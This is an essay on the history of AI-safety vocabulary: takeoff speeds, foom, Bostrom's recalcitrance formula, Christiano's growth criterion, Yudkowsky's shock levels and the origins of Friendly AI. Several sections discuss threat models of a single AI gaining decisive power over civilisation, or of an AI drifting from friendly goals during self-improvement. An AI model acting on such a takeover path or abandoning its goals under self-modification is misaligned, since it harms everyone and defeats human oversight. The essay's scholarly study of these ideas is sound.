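Yudkowsky's earliest known use of the noun "takeoff" is in a message of 12 September 1998. Finney had remarked that the singularity in one of Vinge's novels seemed to come from people joining their minds together rather than from AI. Yudkowsky agreed, but expected the real one to come from AI. He called enhancing human intelligence "a Slow Horizon, with a relatively long takeoff time". In his account, technology makes people smarter, and smarter people then improve the technology. An AI that improves itself needs only one step instead of these two. The methods he had in mind for enhancing people also needed years of preparation and had to start in infancy. "Takeoff" here means a period that can be long or short, and the message doesn't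 contain the terms "hard takeoff" or "soft takeoff".

Vinge already used both terms in his written replies to the commentators. He told More that a slow transition, which he glossed as a "soft takeoff", would be much safer, and that he hoped for one. He told Michael Nielsen about a "soft-takeoff scenario" by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which old-style humans keep the Earth and hard competition prevails everywhere else. He warned Anders Sandberg that a "hard take-off" during an arms race might cause human extinction. He imagined two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good, taking ever bigger risks in the last few hours.

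The replies are undated, but Finney quoted their passage about simulations on 7 September, five days before Yudkowsky's message. Vinge could have revised other sentences later, but nothing suggests that he did.

"Soft take-off" is probably a little older than Vinge's replies. Hanson's comment, which Vinge was answering, contrasts Vinge's view with a "soft take-off" that would last "about a century". Hanson used quotation marks throughout the comment for Vinge's own words, so he was probably quoting Vinge here too, but the source is unknown. One candidate is a 1997 interview with Max and Natasha More, which Vinge mentioned in his replies. In the best-known passage on speed in his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote instead of "an intellectual runaway". He told Kelly (1995), in the *Wired* interview *Singular Visionary*, that machines smarter than people would come soon after machines as smart as people,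 but he didn't call this a takeoff. *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?* (Vinge, 1996), an essay on evolution and the post-human era, doesn't use the term either.

In a statement that Hanson forwarded for him on 16 September, Vinge made the two terms part of a classification of three outcomes "for planning purposes": no singularity (or none that anybody could recognize), a hard takeoff, and a soft takeoff. He did not define either takeoff, but his examples suggest what he meant. He thought AI had a high chance of producing a hard takeoff. Human intelligence enhancement might develop slowly and then become explosive, and it could also surprise the public by emerging from research that seemed irrelevant. "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea of humanity and its machines as one global organism, would probably have a very gentle takeoff. Vinge recalled a man in the audience at a 1982 AI conference who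 thought that this version had happened centuries ago.

Vinge also ranked the outcomes by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet on them. He put a "very hard takeoff" first, arising from large numbers of small networked computers. He put no singularity second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. Enhanced human intelligence and Metaman tied for third.

So Vinge used both terms before any known use by Yudkowsky, who, as one of the thirteen commentators, had good reason to read the replies in which they appear. That is not enough to show that Vinge invented them. The debate came after more than two years of public list messages, and the list had been private for years before that. Economists had also used the word "take-off" since 1956, when Walt Rostow applied it to the point at which a country's growth begins to sustain itself. Nobody in the 1998 debate seems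 to have mentioned Rostow, and the image of an aircraft leaving the ground is obvious enough that several people could have thought of it independently. Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* records that Vinge spoke in a 2008 interview of "what I call a hard take-off". That wording is consistent with his having coined the term, but people also talk that way about terms they have adopted.

### A climb that needs no help

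The earliest explicit definition of "hard takeoff" found so far is in Yudkowsky's SL4 message of August 2001 on the three stages of building a seed AI. He wrote that a hard takeoff means that the AI has begun climbing a curve of self-improvement that needs no significant additional human input and does not stop until the AI has passed human intelligence by a significant margin.

A hard takeoff does not have to be fast. An AI that improved itself without help for ten years and ended up far above people would qualify, while one that reached the same level in a week would not if engineers had to redesign it halfway. Yudkowsky associated hard takeoff with speed because he expected the climb to be fast.

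Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff would probably begin after the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence but well before it equaled a human. Most later definitions instead measure takeoff from the point where AI reaches human level.

This definition suited Yudkowsky's concern with finishing the work on Friendliness first. Once the AI no longer needs its programmers, they may not get another chance to correct it, and how long it takes to improve further matters less. But the definition is hard for an outside observer to apply, because both conditions use the word "significant" and he did not say how much help or how wide a margin would count.

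Four months later, the term was common enough on the Extropians list for people to argue with it. On 27 December, Jones (2001), in *how shall the singularity take off?*, wrote that he had been thinking for over a week about a remark by Yudkowsky, something about people in denial of "the hard-takeoff model of the singularity". He thought the hard takeoff was perhaps the best-known model and asked for alternatives. He suggested that some AIs might try to stop or reverse the growth of AI, as some people oppose technology, and that the result might be a soft takeoff or a series of small failed takeoffs. Jones was quoting from memory, so the words may not be Yudkowsky's, but his message shows that at least one subscriber already connected the hard takeoff with Yudkowsky rather than with Vinge.

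### Vinge's hundred hours

In a talk for the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) defined soft and hard takeoff by how long the transition through the singularity would take. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may not agree on when it began or ended. A hard takeoff takes a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours", and comes without obvious precursors.

Much of his alarm came from a separate condition, the lack of precursors. He compared the start of a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, which people might be unable to plan for. It might be a side effect of an innocent experiment, a marketing success that went further than anyone intended, or the climax of an arms race, as in his 1998 reply to Sandberg. He found it very hard to be optimistic about any of these. To make a soft takeoff more likely, he favored technology that amplifies human intelligence, because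 it might let researchers keep up with events, though he conceded that it might not slow the transition. He also took seriously a friend's warning that people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in their brains, while designed machines might be less destructive.

Vinge's terms applied to more than AI. His example of a hard takeoff was Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", in which a biologist's engineered cells become intelligent and spread. Yudkowsky's 2001 definition refers to an AI improving itself, so it would not cover that story.

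Vinge also gave different durations on different occasions. If Hanson quoted him correctly in 1998, he once used "soft takeoff" to mean one lasting about a century. In an undated interview with the consulting firm Roland Berger, *Should we fear AI and singularity?*, he said that a hard takeoff might take a few months or a few hours, too fast for human planning, and a soft one years or decades. A three-month transition is hard by this definition but falls between the two categories in the 2005 talk.

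In *Better word than "singularity"*, the software entrepreneur Brad Templeton (2008) proposed replacing "the singularity" with "the Takeoff", partly because students of the subject already spoke regularly of hard and soft takeoffs. He also argued that "singularity" misled people with mathematical training and conveyed nothing to anyone else. His main worry was that "Takeoff" might be too mild. When a reader suggested "paradigm shift", he replied that marketers had diluted the phrase until it meant a minor new release of a product.

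### Foom

"Foom" imitates the sound of something going up in flames. It became a term in late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for weeks in blog posts, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman. The foreword to their book collecting the debate defines "foom" as AIs improving their own capabilities very quickly, but the word had a narrower meaning in the debate itself.

Yudkowsky expected a fast increase in capability, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He also expected it to be *local*, meaning that one AI would pull far ahead of everything else in the world, until it could quickly make technical advances that would take people decades. Hanson summarized their largest disagreement as being about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and thought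 Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Locality was the new element, and Hanson considered it the central issue. He thought that machine intelligence could make the whole world economy grow far faster than it ever had, but that innovations would still spread by trade and copying, so no single project would get far ahead of the rest combined. Such growth could be fast enough to count as a hard takeoff, judged by speed alone, without being a foom. The difference matters because in a local takeoff one system's goals may determine what happens to everybody, whereas in a global one many systems and their owners limit one another.

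Later usage lost this distinction. LessWrong's reference entry *AI Takeoff* gives "AI FOOM" as a casual name for takeoff in general. It defines a soft takeoff as self-improvement over years or decades, which may happen because the AI's learning method demands too much of the available hardware or because the AI needs feedback from the real world, which arrives only in real time. Unlike the earlier definitions, the entry treats takeoff as complete only when the AI is capable enough to control the fate of civilization. A system could be far more intelligent than people and still lack the resources for that.

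### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between human-level machine intelligence and radical superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The moderate category improved on Vinge's two categories of 2005, which had left a gap between four days and several years.

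Bostrom also offered a way to reason about which kind to expect:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. It can come from the project that built the system, from the rest of the world (such as through better chips or published research), and from the system itself. *Recalcitrance* is how much effort the system's next gain requires. If ten good engineers produce a gain in a month, doubling the effort should cut the time to half a month, while doubling the recalcitrance instead would raise it to two months.

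The formula gives very different curves depending on how these quantities change. Suppose the system does all the work on itself, so that optimization power equals its intelligence, *I*. Let *I* be 1 at human level, and suppose a system at that level improves at a rate of one unit per year. The time it needs to reach a given higher level then depends only on how recalcitrance changes as *I* rises.

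| Recalcitrance | Time for *I* to reach 2 | Time for *I* to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | 6 months | just under 1 year |
| Stays constant | 8 months | 7 years |
| Rises as √*I* | 10 months | 61 years |
| Rises as *I* | 12 months | 999 years |

When recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. When it falls as 1/*I*, intelligence goes to infinity at the end of the first year, like the curve in Yudkowsky's "infinities" post. When it rises in proportion to intelligence, each gain makes the system more capable and the work harder by the same factor, so progress stays at one unit a year. In these terms, Hanson's 1998 point that people make the easiest improvements first is a claim that recalcitrance rises.

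Bostrom gave reasons to think that recalcitrance, a system's resistance to improvement, might be low or might fall around the human level. If software turned out to be the last obstacle, plenty of computing power could already be available to the first program able to use it. A system that learned to read well could quickly absorb what people have written. If programmers lacked only one key insight, finding it might take the AI from well below human level to well above it in one leap. He also defined a *crossover*, the point after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. This resembles the start of Yudkowsky's hard takeoff but is easier to reach, since an AI that does 60% of the work is past the crossover even though it still needs a great deal of human help.

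Intelligence has no agreed unit, so nobody can measure recalcitrance and calculate a date from it. The formula is more useful for helping people who expect different takeoffs see whether they disagree about how much effort will go into improving an AI or about how quickly improvement gets harder.

### Christiano's criterion

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by economic growth rather than by changes in the machine itself. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast.

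World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense, with output doubling in four years, would require growth of about 19% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown.

He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build one that is merely very powerful and already worth a great deal of money. Because many people will be trying to build useful systems, he thought a large jump from useless to overwhelming was unlikely. He did not deny the intelligence explosion, but he saw the main dispute as being about what the world looks like *before* superintelligence. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the economy earlier, and superintelligence arrives in a world that weaker AI has already changed.

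According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson, whose predicted future relied on uploaded human brains and looked less likely as machine learning advanced. The essay compares the original debate's standing among transhumanists to that of the Scopes trial.

Christiano's test uses numbers that economists publish. It also doesn't require a definition of human-level AI, as every definition based on a duration does. But a large change in AI might not show up in economic output. A company might keep its best system for internal research, or laws might keep AI out of medicine and construction. Astral Codex Ten also jokes that after AIs have wiped out humanity, the test works only if someone can put a dollar value on the technologies the AIs make for themselves.

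### One trajectory under five definitions

Suppose an AI reaches human level at month 0. Until month 6 it needs engineers to diagnose its failures and choose what to change. From then on it improves without significant human input, and at month 30 it is far beyond any person. World output doubles over the four years that end at month 12, largely because of earlier and weaker systems. The first doubling of output within a single year runs from month 18 to month 30.

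| Definition | Deciding fact | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | No significant human input from month 6 until far past human level | Hard takeoff |
| Vinge, 2005 | The transition takes two and a half years | Soft takeoff |
| Foom, 2008 | The climb takes years rather than weeks or hours | Not a foom |
| Bostrom, 2014 | 30 months from human level to far superhuman | Moderate takeoff |
| Christiano, 2018 | The four-year doubling is complete before the one-year doubling begins | Slow takeoff |

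The same events count as a hard takeoff in Yudkowsky's usage and a soft one in Vinge's, so two people could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether the takeoff was hard.

Changing the story slightly shows which facts each definition depends on. Suppose the AI's owner uses it only for research inside the company, and world output keeps growing at 3% until month 30, then doubles within a year. Christiano's label changes from slow to fast, though the AI has done exactly what it did before. The other labels stay the same.

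Suppose instead that engineers have to redesign part of the system every few weeks until month 30. Yudkowsky's label no longer applies, because the system needs significant human input to keep improving. The takeoff is still moderate by Bostrom's definition and soft by Vinge's, since neither definition depends on who does the work.

The case would be harder to classify if the AI made nearly all of its progress in the last 80 hours. Going from human level to far superhuman would still take 30 months, so Bostrom's label would not change. Whether Vinge would call it a hard takeoff depends on whether the transition began at month 0 or in the final week, and on whether two years of human-level AI count as an obvious precursor. It would be a foom only if this one system far outpaced the rest of the world.

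Under Christiano's definition, a slow takeoff might give governments only a few years to respond, during which the world economy would be growing about six times as fast as it does now. Somebody who reads that experts expect a slow takeoff, without knowing how the term is defined, might conclude that governments will have decades.

### "Takeoff" in 2025 and 2026

Some recent writers use "takeoff" for something already under way. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "the takeoff has started". He expected a manageable process in which each astonishing advance soon becomes routine. Vinge's soft takeoff, whose beginning people can dispute, fits his remark best of the five definitions. By Bostrom's definition, takeoff begins when a machine reaches human level, which Altman did not claim had happened.

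The takeoff supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, estimates the time between milestones, from an AI that can do the work of the best programmers at an AI company, through AIs that surpass human researchers, to general superintelligence. It treats takeoff as a duration, as Vinge and Bostrom do, but measures it from the mastery of one skill, programming, rather than from human-level ability in general. A forecaster who uses this starting point will report a longer takeoff than one who starts from an AI that can do everything a person can, even if both expect the same events on the same dates.

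*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates the speed of AI progress from its smoothness. It assumes that AI will improve without large jumps *relative to the computing power and research effort that go into it*, which puts no limit on progress per calendar year. If AI systems supplied a hundred times as much research effort, progress could be smooth in this sense and still take only weeks. "Soft" had suggested both that progress has no jumps and that people have time to react, but the paper assumes only that there are no jumps.

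By 2026 "recursive self-improvement" was being used for part of what "hard takeoff" had meant. Anthropic's definition of the term is close to Yudkowsky's 2001 test, since both depend on whether people are still needed and neither specifies a speed. But Anthropic's definition doesn't require the AI to reach any particular level. An AI that built a slightly better successor and then got stuck would satisfy it, whereas a hard takeoff requires improvement to continue well past human intelligence.

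In the press, "foom" still suggests a sudden change, but no longer a single system outpacing the rest of the world. When *Der Spiegel* asked in 2026 whether AI would soon go "foom", it was describing an industry of companies trying to automate their own research. Hanson argued for much of the 2008 debate that a future with many competitors was more likely, and he saw this as a reason not to expect a foom.

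## Future shock levels

In 1999 Yudkowsky published a short web page that sorted future technologies into five "shock levels", SL0 to SL4, according to how disturbing people find them. A person's level is the highest one whose technologies they can think about calmly. Fear, awe and blind enthusiasm are all signs that an idea lies above someone's level. Yudkowsky did not expect most people to stay calm when they first heard about a self-improving AI.

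Yudkowsky took the term "future shock" from Alvin Toffler's 1970 book *Future Shock*. In *How shocked will you be by the future?*, Hughes (2011) recounts Toffler's argument that society was becoming "super-industrial" so quickly that people would suffer "shattering stress and disorientation", which Toffler blamed for most social problems. Toffler's shock comes from living through too much change, whereas Yudkowsky's can come from merely hearing about a change that may never happen. According to Hughes, Yudkowsky devised the levels after talking with many kinds of futurists and noticing that some groups found certain ideas much harder to take than others did.

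| Level | Examples | People Yudkowsky placed there |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The technology of everyday life | Most people, including journalists and politicians |
| SL1 | Virtual reality, living to be a hundred | Scientists, programmers, early adopters |
| SL2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets, major genetic engineering | The average science-fiction fan |
| SL3 | Nanotechnology, human-equivalent AI, uploading | Extropians and other transhumanists |
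| SL4 | The Singularity, planet-sized computers, complete redesign of one's own mind | Singularitarians and hardly anyone else |

Medical immortality means that medicine can prevent death from age and disease. Uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer and running it there as a program.

### How far above the listener

Yudkowsky thought that a listener's reaction depends on how far an idea is above their own level. He expected an idea one level up to produce enthusiasm, and an idea two levels up to produce either wild enthusiasm or disbelief. Three levels would frighten people, and four might get the speaker burned at the stake. These were rules of thumb, not survey findings. In practice, they meant finding out a listener's level and starting just above it. Somebody who still worries about virtual reality can probably cope with medical immortality, but not yet with uploading.

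On 2 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) offered the Extropians list more advice in *Memetics*, which gave ten mock commandments for spreading transhumanist ideas. The third was to give the audience enough future shock to feel, but not so much that it "runs screaming into the night". Another was to begin with knowledge and an end to the suffering of the poor, and to leave immortality and wealth for later, because people have learned to disapprove of wanting those for themselves. He advised leaving most of a short article's caveats to linked web pages. He also required everything in the article to be true, including the emotions it aroused, which had to last once the reader knew the whole story.

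In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky sorted whole audiences in a similar way. Programmers and internet tycoons would get the full Singularitarian message, and other technology enthusiasts a milder one. He worried about the reactions of politicians, television reporters and truck drivers who had lost their jobs, among others. He was willing to tone down introductory pages but saw no point in doing the same to advanced ones, because he expected opponents to accuse Singularitarians of plotting the end of humanity whatever they admitted to. He also thought the safest path relied on most people not hearing about the Singularity, or not believing in it, though he doubted this would last. Sorting audiences can therefore help a speaker decide whom not to tell about an idea, as well as how to explain it gently.

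Suppose a programmer likes virtual reality and hopes to live to a hundred, which puts her at SL1. A friend tells her that a machine could one day scan her brain and run her mind on a computer after her body dies. This idea, called uploading, is two levels above hers, so he should expect disbelief or wild enthusiasm, neither of which is a good start to a careful discussion. He would do better to begin with medicine that repairs the damage of ageing, which is only one level up. Once she is used to that, he could ask about replacing a small piece of damaged brain with an artificial part, and then about replacing the whole brain.

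She might get through all these steps, lose any sense of shock, and still refuse, perhaps because she thinks the program would be a copy of her and she herself would be dead. The scale helped her friend get to the real question of whether she would survive, but it can't help either of them answer it. Philosophers who have discussed uploading for decades disagree about it too.

### A list named after a level

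The SL4 list's name, taken from the top of the scale, signalled that Yudkowsky expected subscribers to be past amazement at the Singularity, so that they could discuss it in detail. This fits the preference for advanced topics that he described in 2002.

The name was in use within weeks of the list's founding. On 12 March 2000, in a message with "[SL4]" in its subject line, a subscriber called Patrick forwarded a *Washington Post* article about Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who feared that new technologies might cause "something like extinction" within two generations.

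### From calm to fascination

By the autumn of 2000, people were using the scale in ways Yudkowsky had not intended. Alex Future Bokov suggested on the Extropians list that Extropians and New Agers both score high on it, and that they differ because Extropians also think critically. On 14 October, Yudkowsky replied that the levels were supposed to measure what no longer shocks people, not what they know about. By that measure, he placed New Agers at about SL −3, because pyramids could still impress them.

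But he also saw that almost everyone was using the levels to describe what fascinates people. He wrote that he generally let the audience decide such things, so he should probably revise the document "one of these days".

The two meanings can give opposite results. Someone thrilled by the Singularity is at SL4 if the scale measures fascination, but on the original definition the thrill shows that they have not reached SL4. An expert who has discussed the subject for years and is bored by it would be at SL4 on the original definition but might not be on the newer one.

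Yudkowsky's own writing probably encouraged the change. In April 1999 he praised the Extropians at their best for "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock", as if shock were a pleasure. *The Plan to Singularity* directed readers who were "just in it for the future shock" to the sections they would enjoy most.

The Foresight Institute, which promoted the scale to its readers, kept closer to the original. It asked which level they could face with "calm acceptance", and suggested that they had probably chosen correctly if the lower levels seemed boring and the higher ones flaky. But "flaky" introduced disbelief, and people can disbelieve an idea without being upset by it. Although the institute stressed that it was not endorsing any level as correct, it called the scale a key tool of "memetic engineering", the deliberate spreading of ideas, and recommended careful wording to move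 people to higher levels.

By 2008 the levels had appeared in lecture notes for a class at MIT. In *Society in Motion*, Rising (2008) listed them alongside Toffler's book without mentioning Yudkowsky. The science-fiction fan at SL2 is "obsessed" with futuristic technology, the transhumanist at SL3 wants to become that technology, and people at SL4 advocate the Singularity. Rising introduced the list as a taxonomy of how people accept future shock, but most of his descriptions are of enthusiasts, and none mentions staying calm.

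### A fifth level

In 1999 Yudkowsky joked that if there was a Shock Level Five, he wasn't sure he wanted to know about it. In 2010 a LessWrong contributor writing as Roko proposed one in the post *Shock Level 5: Big Worlds and Modal Realism*. A "big world" is a universe so large that every arrangement of matter occurs in it many times and each person has exact copies elsewhere. Modal realism is the philosopher David Lewis's view that every possible world is as real as this one.

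These ideas can disturb people, but they don't extend the scale in the same direction. SL1 to SL4 contain things that somebody might build, whereas a big world, if we live in one, has always existed and nobody could build or prevent it. The proposal makes sense if the scale ranks ideas by how hard they are to hear calmly, but then many other ideas belong on it too, such as the view that nobody has free will. The fifth level does not seem to have caught on.

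### Does the scale measure anything?

The levels help speakers remember that an idea one audience finds ordinary may frighten another. But Yudkowsky supplied no questionnaire or other procedure for finding someone's level. *Are You a Transhuman*, an earlier book by the futurist FM-2030, did try to get readers to assess themselves, with chapters on questions such as how future-oriented they were.

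A more basic problem is that the scale puts very different technologies in a single order. Somebody who is calm about SL3 should also be calm about SL1 and SL2. If we ask people whether they are calm about each of the four levels above SL0, they can answer in 2⁴ = 16 ways, but only five fit the scale: calm about none, SL1 only, SL1 and SL2, SL1 to SL3, or all four. A survey could find out how many people give one of those five answers. An engineer who works happily on human-level AI but finds the genetic engineering of children abhorrent, for example, would not.

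Peter de Blanc raised a different objection in *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*. He treated the levels as beliefs about which technologies will exist, and noted that people's levels mostly go up as they learn more. A rational person should not be able to predict that their estimate will rise, because they could raise it now. He blamed the habit of imagining only the most likely future.

De Blanc's example has four possible technologies: molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion. An ignorant futurist gives each a 20% chance in the next century. A better-informed one gives them 70%, 8%, 1% and 1%. Both sets add up to 80%, so the two futurists expect the same number of breakthroughs on average. But if each describes only the most likely future, the ignorant one leaves out all four technologies and the informed one includes molecular manufacturing.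 People then assign the first to SL0 and the second to SL3. De Blanc made an exception for SL4, which depends on one powerful technology, superhuman intelligence, rather than on adding up many.

Commenters replied that the scale measured comfort, which can rise predictably without any irrationality. A person who stands at the edge of a cliff every day for a month can expect to be less afraid of heights by the end. One commenter, a former Singularitarian, was comfortable discussing the wildest scenarios without believing they would happen. This is a good answer to de Blanc's argument if the scale is defined as it was in 1999. It does not defend people who treat a higher level as a sign of being right. De Blanc had described the scale that way because he thought people used it so.

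### When disagreement looks like timidity

Once people think of higher levels as better, they can dismiss an opponent as someone who has not yet got over the shock. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, an advocate of brain preservation, does something similar without using the scale. In *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, he imagines people in 2110 concluding that their grandparents died because they refused uploading, and that however clear the science was, they could not really accept that they were physical machines. But the programmer in the earlier example could accept that she is a physical machine and still deny that a second machine would be her.

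Bill Joy is harder to classify. He found nanotechnology credible and had worked on his warning for six months, and the internet pioneer Stewart Brand calls him "phlegmatic" in the article that Patrick forwarded. Joy was also deeply worried, because he thought self-replicating technologies would be easier to obtain than nuclear weapons, so a single malicious person could do enormous harm. If any fear counts as shock, he was below SL3. But his fear came from an argument, which getting used to nanotechnology would not have refuted.

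The best defence of the scale is that it was meant to measure only whether a person can consider an idea without panic or rapture. Considered worry does not count as shock, and people at the same level may disagree about everything else. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and he did not regard this as a failure to reach SL3. He later argued in *Eutopia is Scary* that even a good future would frighten us, but he called "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all non-sequiturs.

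This defence works, but it makes the scale harder to apply. To tell Joy's worry from simple future shock, we have to judge whether his reasons are any good, which means already having the discussion that the scale was supposed to prepare us for.

### The levels in 2025 and 2026

Several technologies on the scale now exist. Shops sell virtual-reality headsets, hundreds of thousands of people are over a hundred years old, and doctors treat some inherited diseases by editing patients' genes. AI matches or exceeds human experts in much of mathematics and programming, so a good part of "human-equivalent AI", an SL3 technology, has arrived. Medical immortality and mind uploading do not exist.

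The technologies did not arrive in the order of the levels. Many people now use AI at work without thinking much about it, though they have never accepted the idea of medical immortality, which the scale ranks as easier to accept. Familiarity seems to have calmed them more than any step-by-step introduction to stranger ideas.

The numbered levels have little or no place in the AI debate of 2025 and 2026, but Toffler's phrase "future shock" is still in use. *How to Conduct Future Shock*, an essay by the transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (2024, updated February 2026), begins with the film-maker Tyler Perry, who cancelled an $800 million expansion of his studio after seeing a demonstration of Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video system. "It's shocking to me," Perry said, and he did not see how the film industry would survive. Video generation is modest next to anything at SL3, but it shocked Perry because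 his business was at stake. The scale does not account for what a listener stands to lose.

Recent writers on AI have also graded technologies, but by their effects rather than by the listener's reaction. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* discusses a ranking of inventions by how much they change the world, with electricity above the internet. Sceptics in that discussion hold that AI may turn out to be "only internet big". A low score for AI on that scale is a claim about AI, which others can check against its later effects.

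## Friendly AI

In September 2000, Yudkowsky began using the term *Friendly AI*. The capital F marked a technical term, since a Friendly AI would be reliably good for people but not necessarily warm or good company. He called the property *Friendliness* and an AI that lacked it *unFriendly*.

### From small f to capital F

"Friendly" first appeared in these arguments as an ordinary word. In March 1999 a subscriber called den Otter quoted Yudkowsky as writing that superintelligent AIs would not necessarily be "more hostile or less friendly" than superintelligent humans. The idea behind the later term had already appeared in December 1998, when Bostrom proposed on the Extropians list that people build strong moral drives into superintelligences so that they would be kind to us. Yudkowsky (1998) rejected the proposal because he expected a superintelligence to discover the correct morality for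 itself.

The term "Friendly AI" took shape in an argument that began when a subscriber called Zero Powers asked why an AI would want to be friendly. He understood why people would want it to be, but said that in the AI's place he would feel exploited by lesser minds with their "puny, little problems". On 5 September 2000, Yudkowsky replied that a human would feel this way because evolution had given people instincts for noticing exploitation, which an AI would not share. He added that if all ultimate goals are arbitrary, a superintelligence should do what we ask "for lack of anything better to do".

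Hal Finney made the related point that day that a system would already need some way of ranking goals to choose its own, so the idea was like proving your own axioms. Yudkowsky answered that in that case there was no problem. But if an AI simply takes the goals its programmers give it, their mistakes become its goals. Elsewhere in the thread, he wrote that one designs an AI that can recover from the programmers' mistakes "because it is one's friend". Zero Powers thought this depended on "a very thin line of 'what-ifs'". Yudkowsky denied that the AI would return kindness for kindness. He thought programmers needed a friendly attitude because they would then tell the AI the truth and try to help it understand, which he considered necessary for building a coherent mind.

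On 14 September, Yudkowsky decided that he had to drop his other work and "go write a Webpage specifically about Friendly AI". This is the earliest use found of the capitalized term. Ten days later he complained that nobody in the argument bothered to distinguish subgoals from supergoals. On 28 September, in *Frontiers of Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2000) asked the list two design questions of the kind he considered valid. The next day Andrew Lias asked what "friendly" meant, and Yudkowsky quoted a definition from his unfinished page. An AI would be at least a partial success if it never destroyed or modified a sentient being without permission, and tried to fulfil legitimate requests after checking them for unintended consequences.

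Later reference works credit Yudkowsky with coining "Friendly AI". The evidence is unusually good because his own messages record the change from ordinary word to technical term over a few weeks. The term had reached SL4 by October, when Yudkowsky mentioned exchanging comments on Friendly AI with Goertzel there. He had also given a talk on the subject at a Foresight Institute gathering, with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in the audience. The novelist Damien Broderick doubted that the idea would appeal to mainstream AI researchers. He thought they would find it premature, as if the makers of horse-drawn buggies were designing a windshield to withstand the sound barrier. Yudkowsky replied, "The day they build a self-improving horse and buggy..."

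In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced on 18 April that a page he had planned as a small part of *Coding a Transhuman AI* had grown to 740 kilobytes, while the rest of the work totalled 360. The finished version came out as a separate document on 15 June.

### One goal at the top

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined a *supergoal* as something the AI values for its own sake, and a *subgoal* as something it values only for what it expects the subgoal to lead to. For example, a woman opens her car door to drive to work, and works to earn money. If she loses her job, she no longer has that reason to open the car door at eight in the morning.

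He used a numerical example to show how means get their value from ends. Suppose achieving A is worth 14.81 more to the AI than not achieving it. An event with an 83% chance of leading to A is then worth 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. If the AI learns that the event won't lead to A, the event is worth nothing. In principle, an AI with enough computing power could do without subgoals and work out from scratch how much each action would contribute to its supergoal.

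In his design, Friendliness is the only supergoal. The AI plays chess, answers questions or improves its own code only because it expects these activities to serve Friendliness. It therefore has no other desires for Friendliness to overrule, unlike a robot that wants to do harm but has a rule against it. He warned programmers not to turn their own subgoals into supergoals for the AI. If they wanted it to focus on self-improvement, they should ask themselves why. They wanted this because a more capable Friendly AI could later help people more, and the AI could improve itself for the same reason.

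He based the content of Friendliness mostly on letting people decide for themselves. The AI should not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, should try to address them where it finds them, and should try to fulfil people's requests. But he considered defining this content a small part of the job. Getting the AI to learn what is Friendly was harder, and getting it to *want* to learn was the problem that set Friendly AI apart from the rest of AI. An AI that wanted to learn could correct its programmers' mistakes about content, whereas one that followed a list of rules would keep them.

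Yudkowsky designed Friendly AI for the most dangerous case. A cautious planner of a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic when estimating revenue, but ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy trucks, when calculating the bridge's strength. In the same way, Yudkowsky assumed a hard takeoff within weeks or hours and an AI with its own advanced nanotechnology. An AI that stayed Friendly with that much power could probably run a city's traffic lights safely, but an AI that ran traffic lights safely might not stay Friendly with that much power. He also argued that because a traffic AI affects a few million lives and a superintelligence affects billions, even a 0.1% chance of a superintelligence deserves about as much weight as the certainty of a traffic AI.

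### Why it should survive self-improvement

A seed AI can rewrite any part of itself, including its goals. Suppose a Friendly AI considers a change that would make it care only about chess. It judges the change by its current goals and rejects it, because it predicts that the altered AI would neglect people. Its next version reasons in the same way.

Yudkowsky thought this was the only protection that could last. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. He argued that an AI would eventually remove a rule that served none of its purposes, just as it would eventually rewrite a fast sorting routine that programmers had deleted, because the routine was useful. Programmers who tried to protect one unwanted rule with another would need a third to protect the second, and would come to fear every gain in the AI's intelligence.

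Matt Gingell had described the main worry, that a friendly AI could become unfriendly as it changed, in September 2000. On one view, friendly minds form a compact region of possible minds, and an AI that starts near the middle can change a good deal without leaving it. On another, which he attributed to Eugene Leitl, friendly and unfriendly minds are so closely intermixed that a small change can produce either kind. Gingell found the second view more plausible because he thought no mind could foresee what a much better mind would do. Yudkowsky agreed that changes would build up if only inertia held the AI's motives in place. But he argued that an AI that knew its motives could be wrong would keep looking for the right ones, and that each improvement in its intelligence would help it find them.

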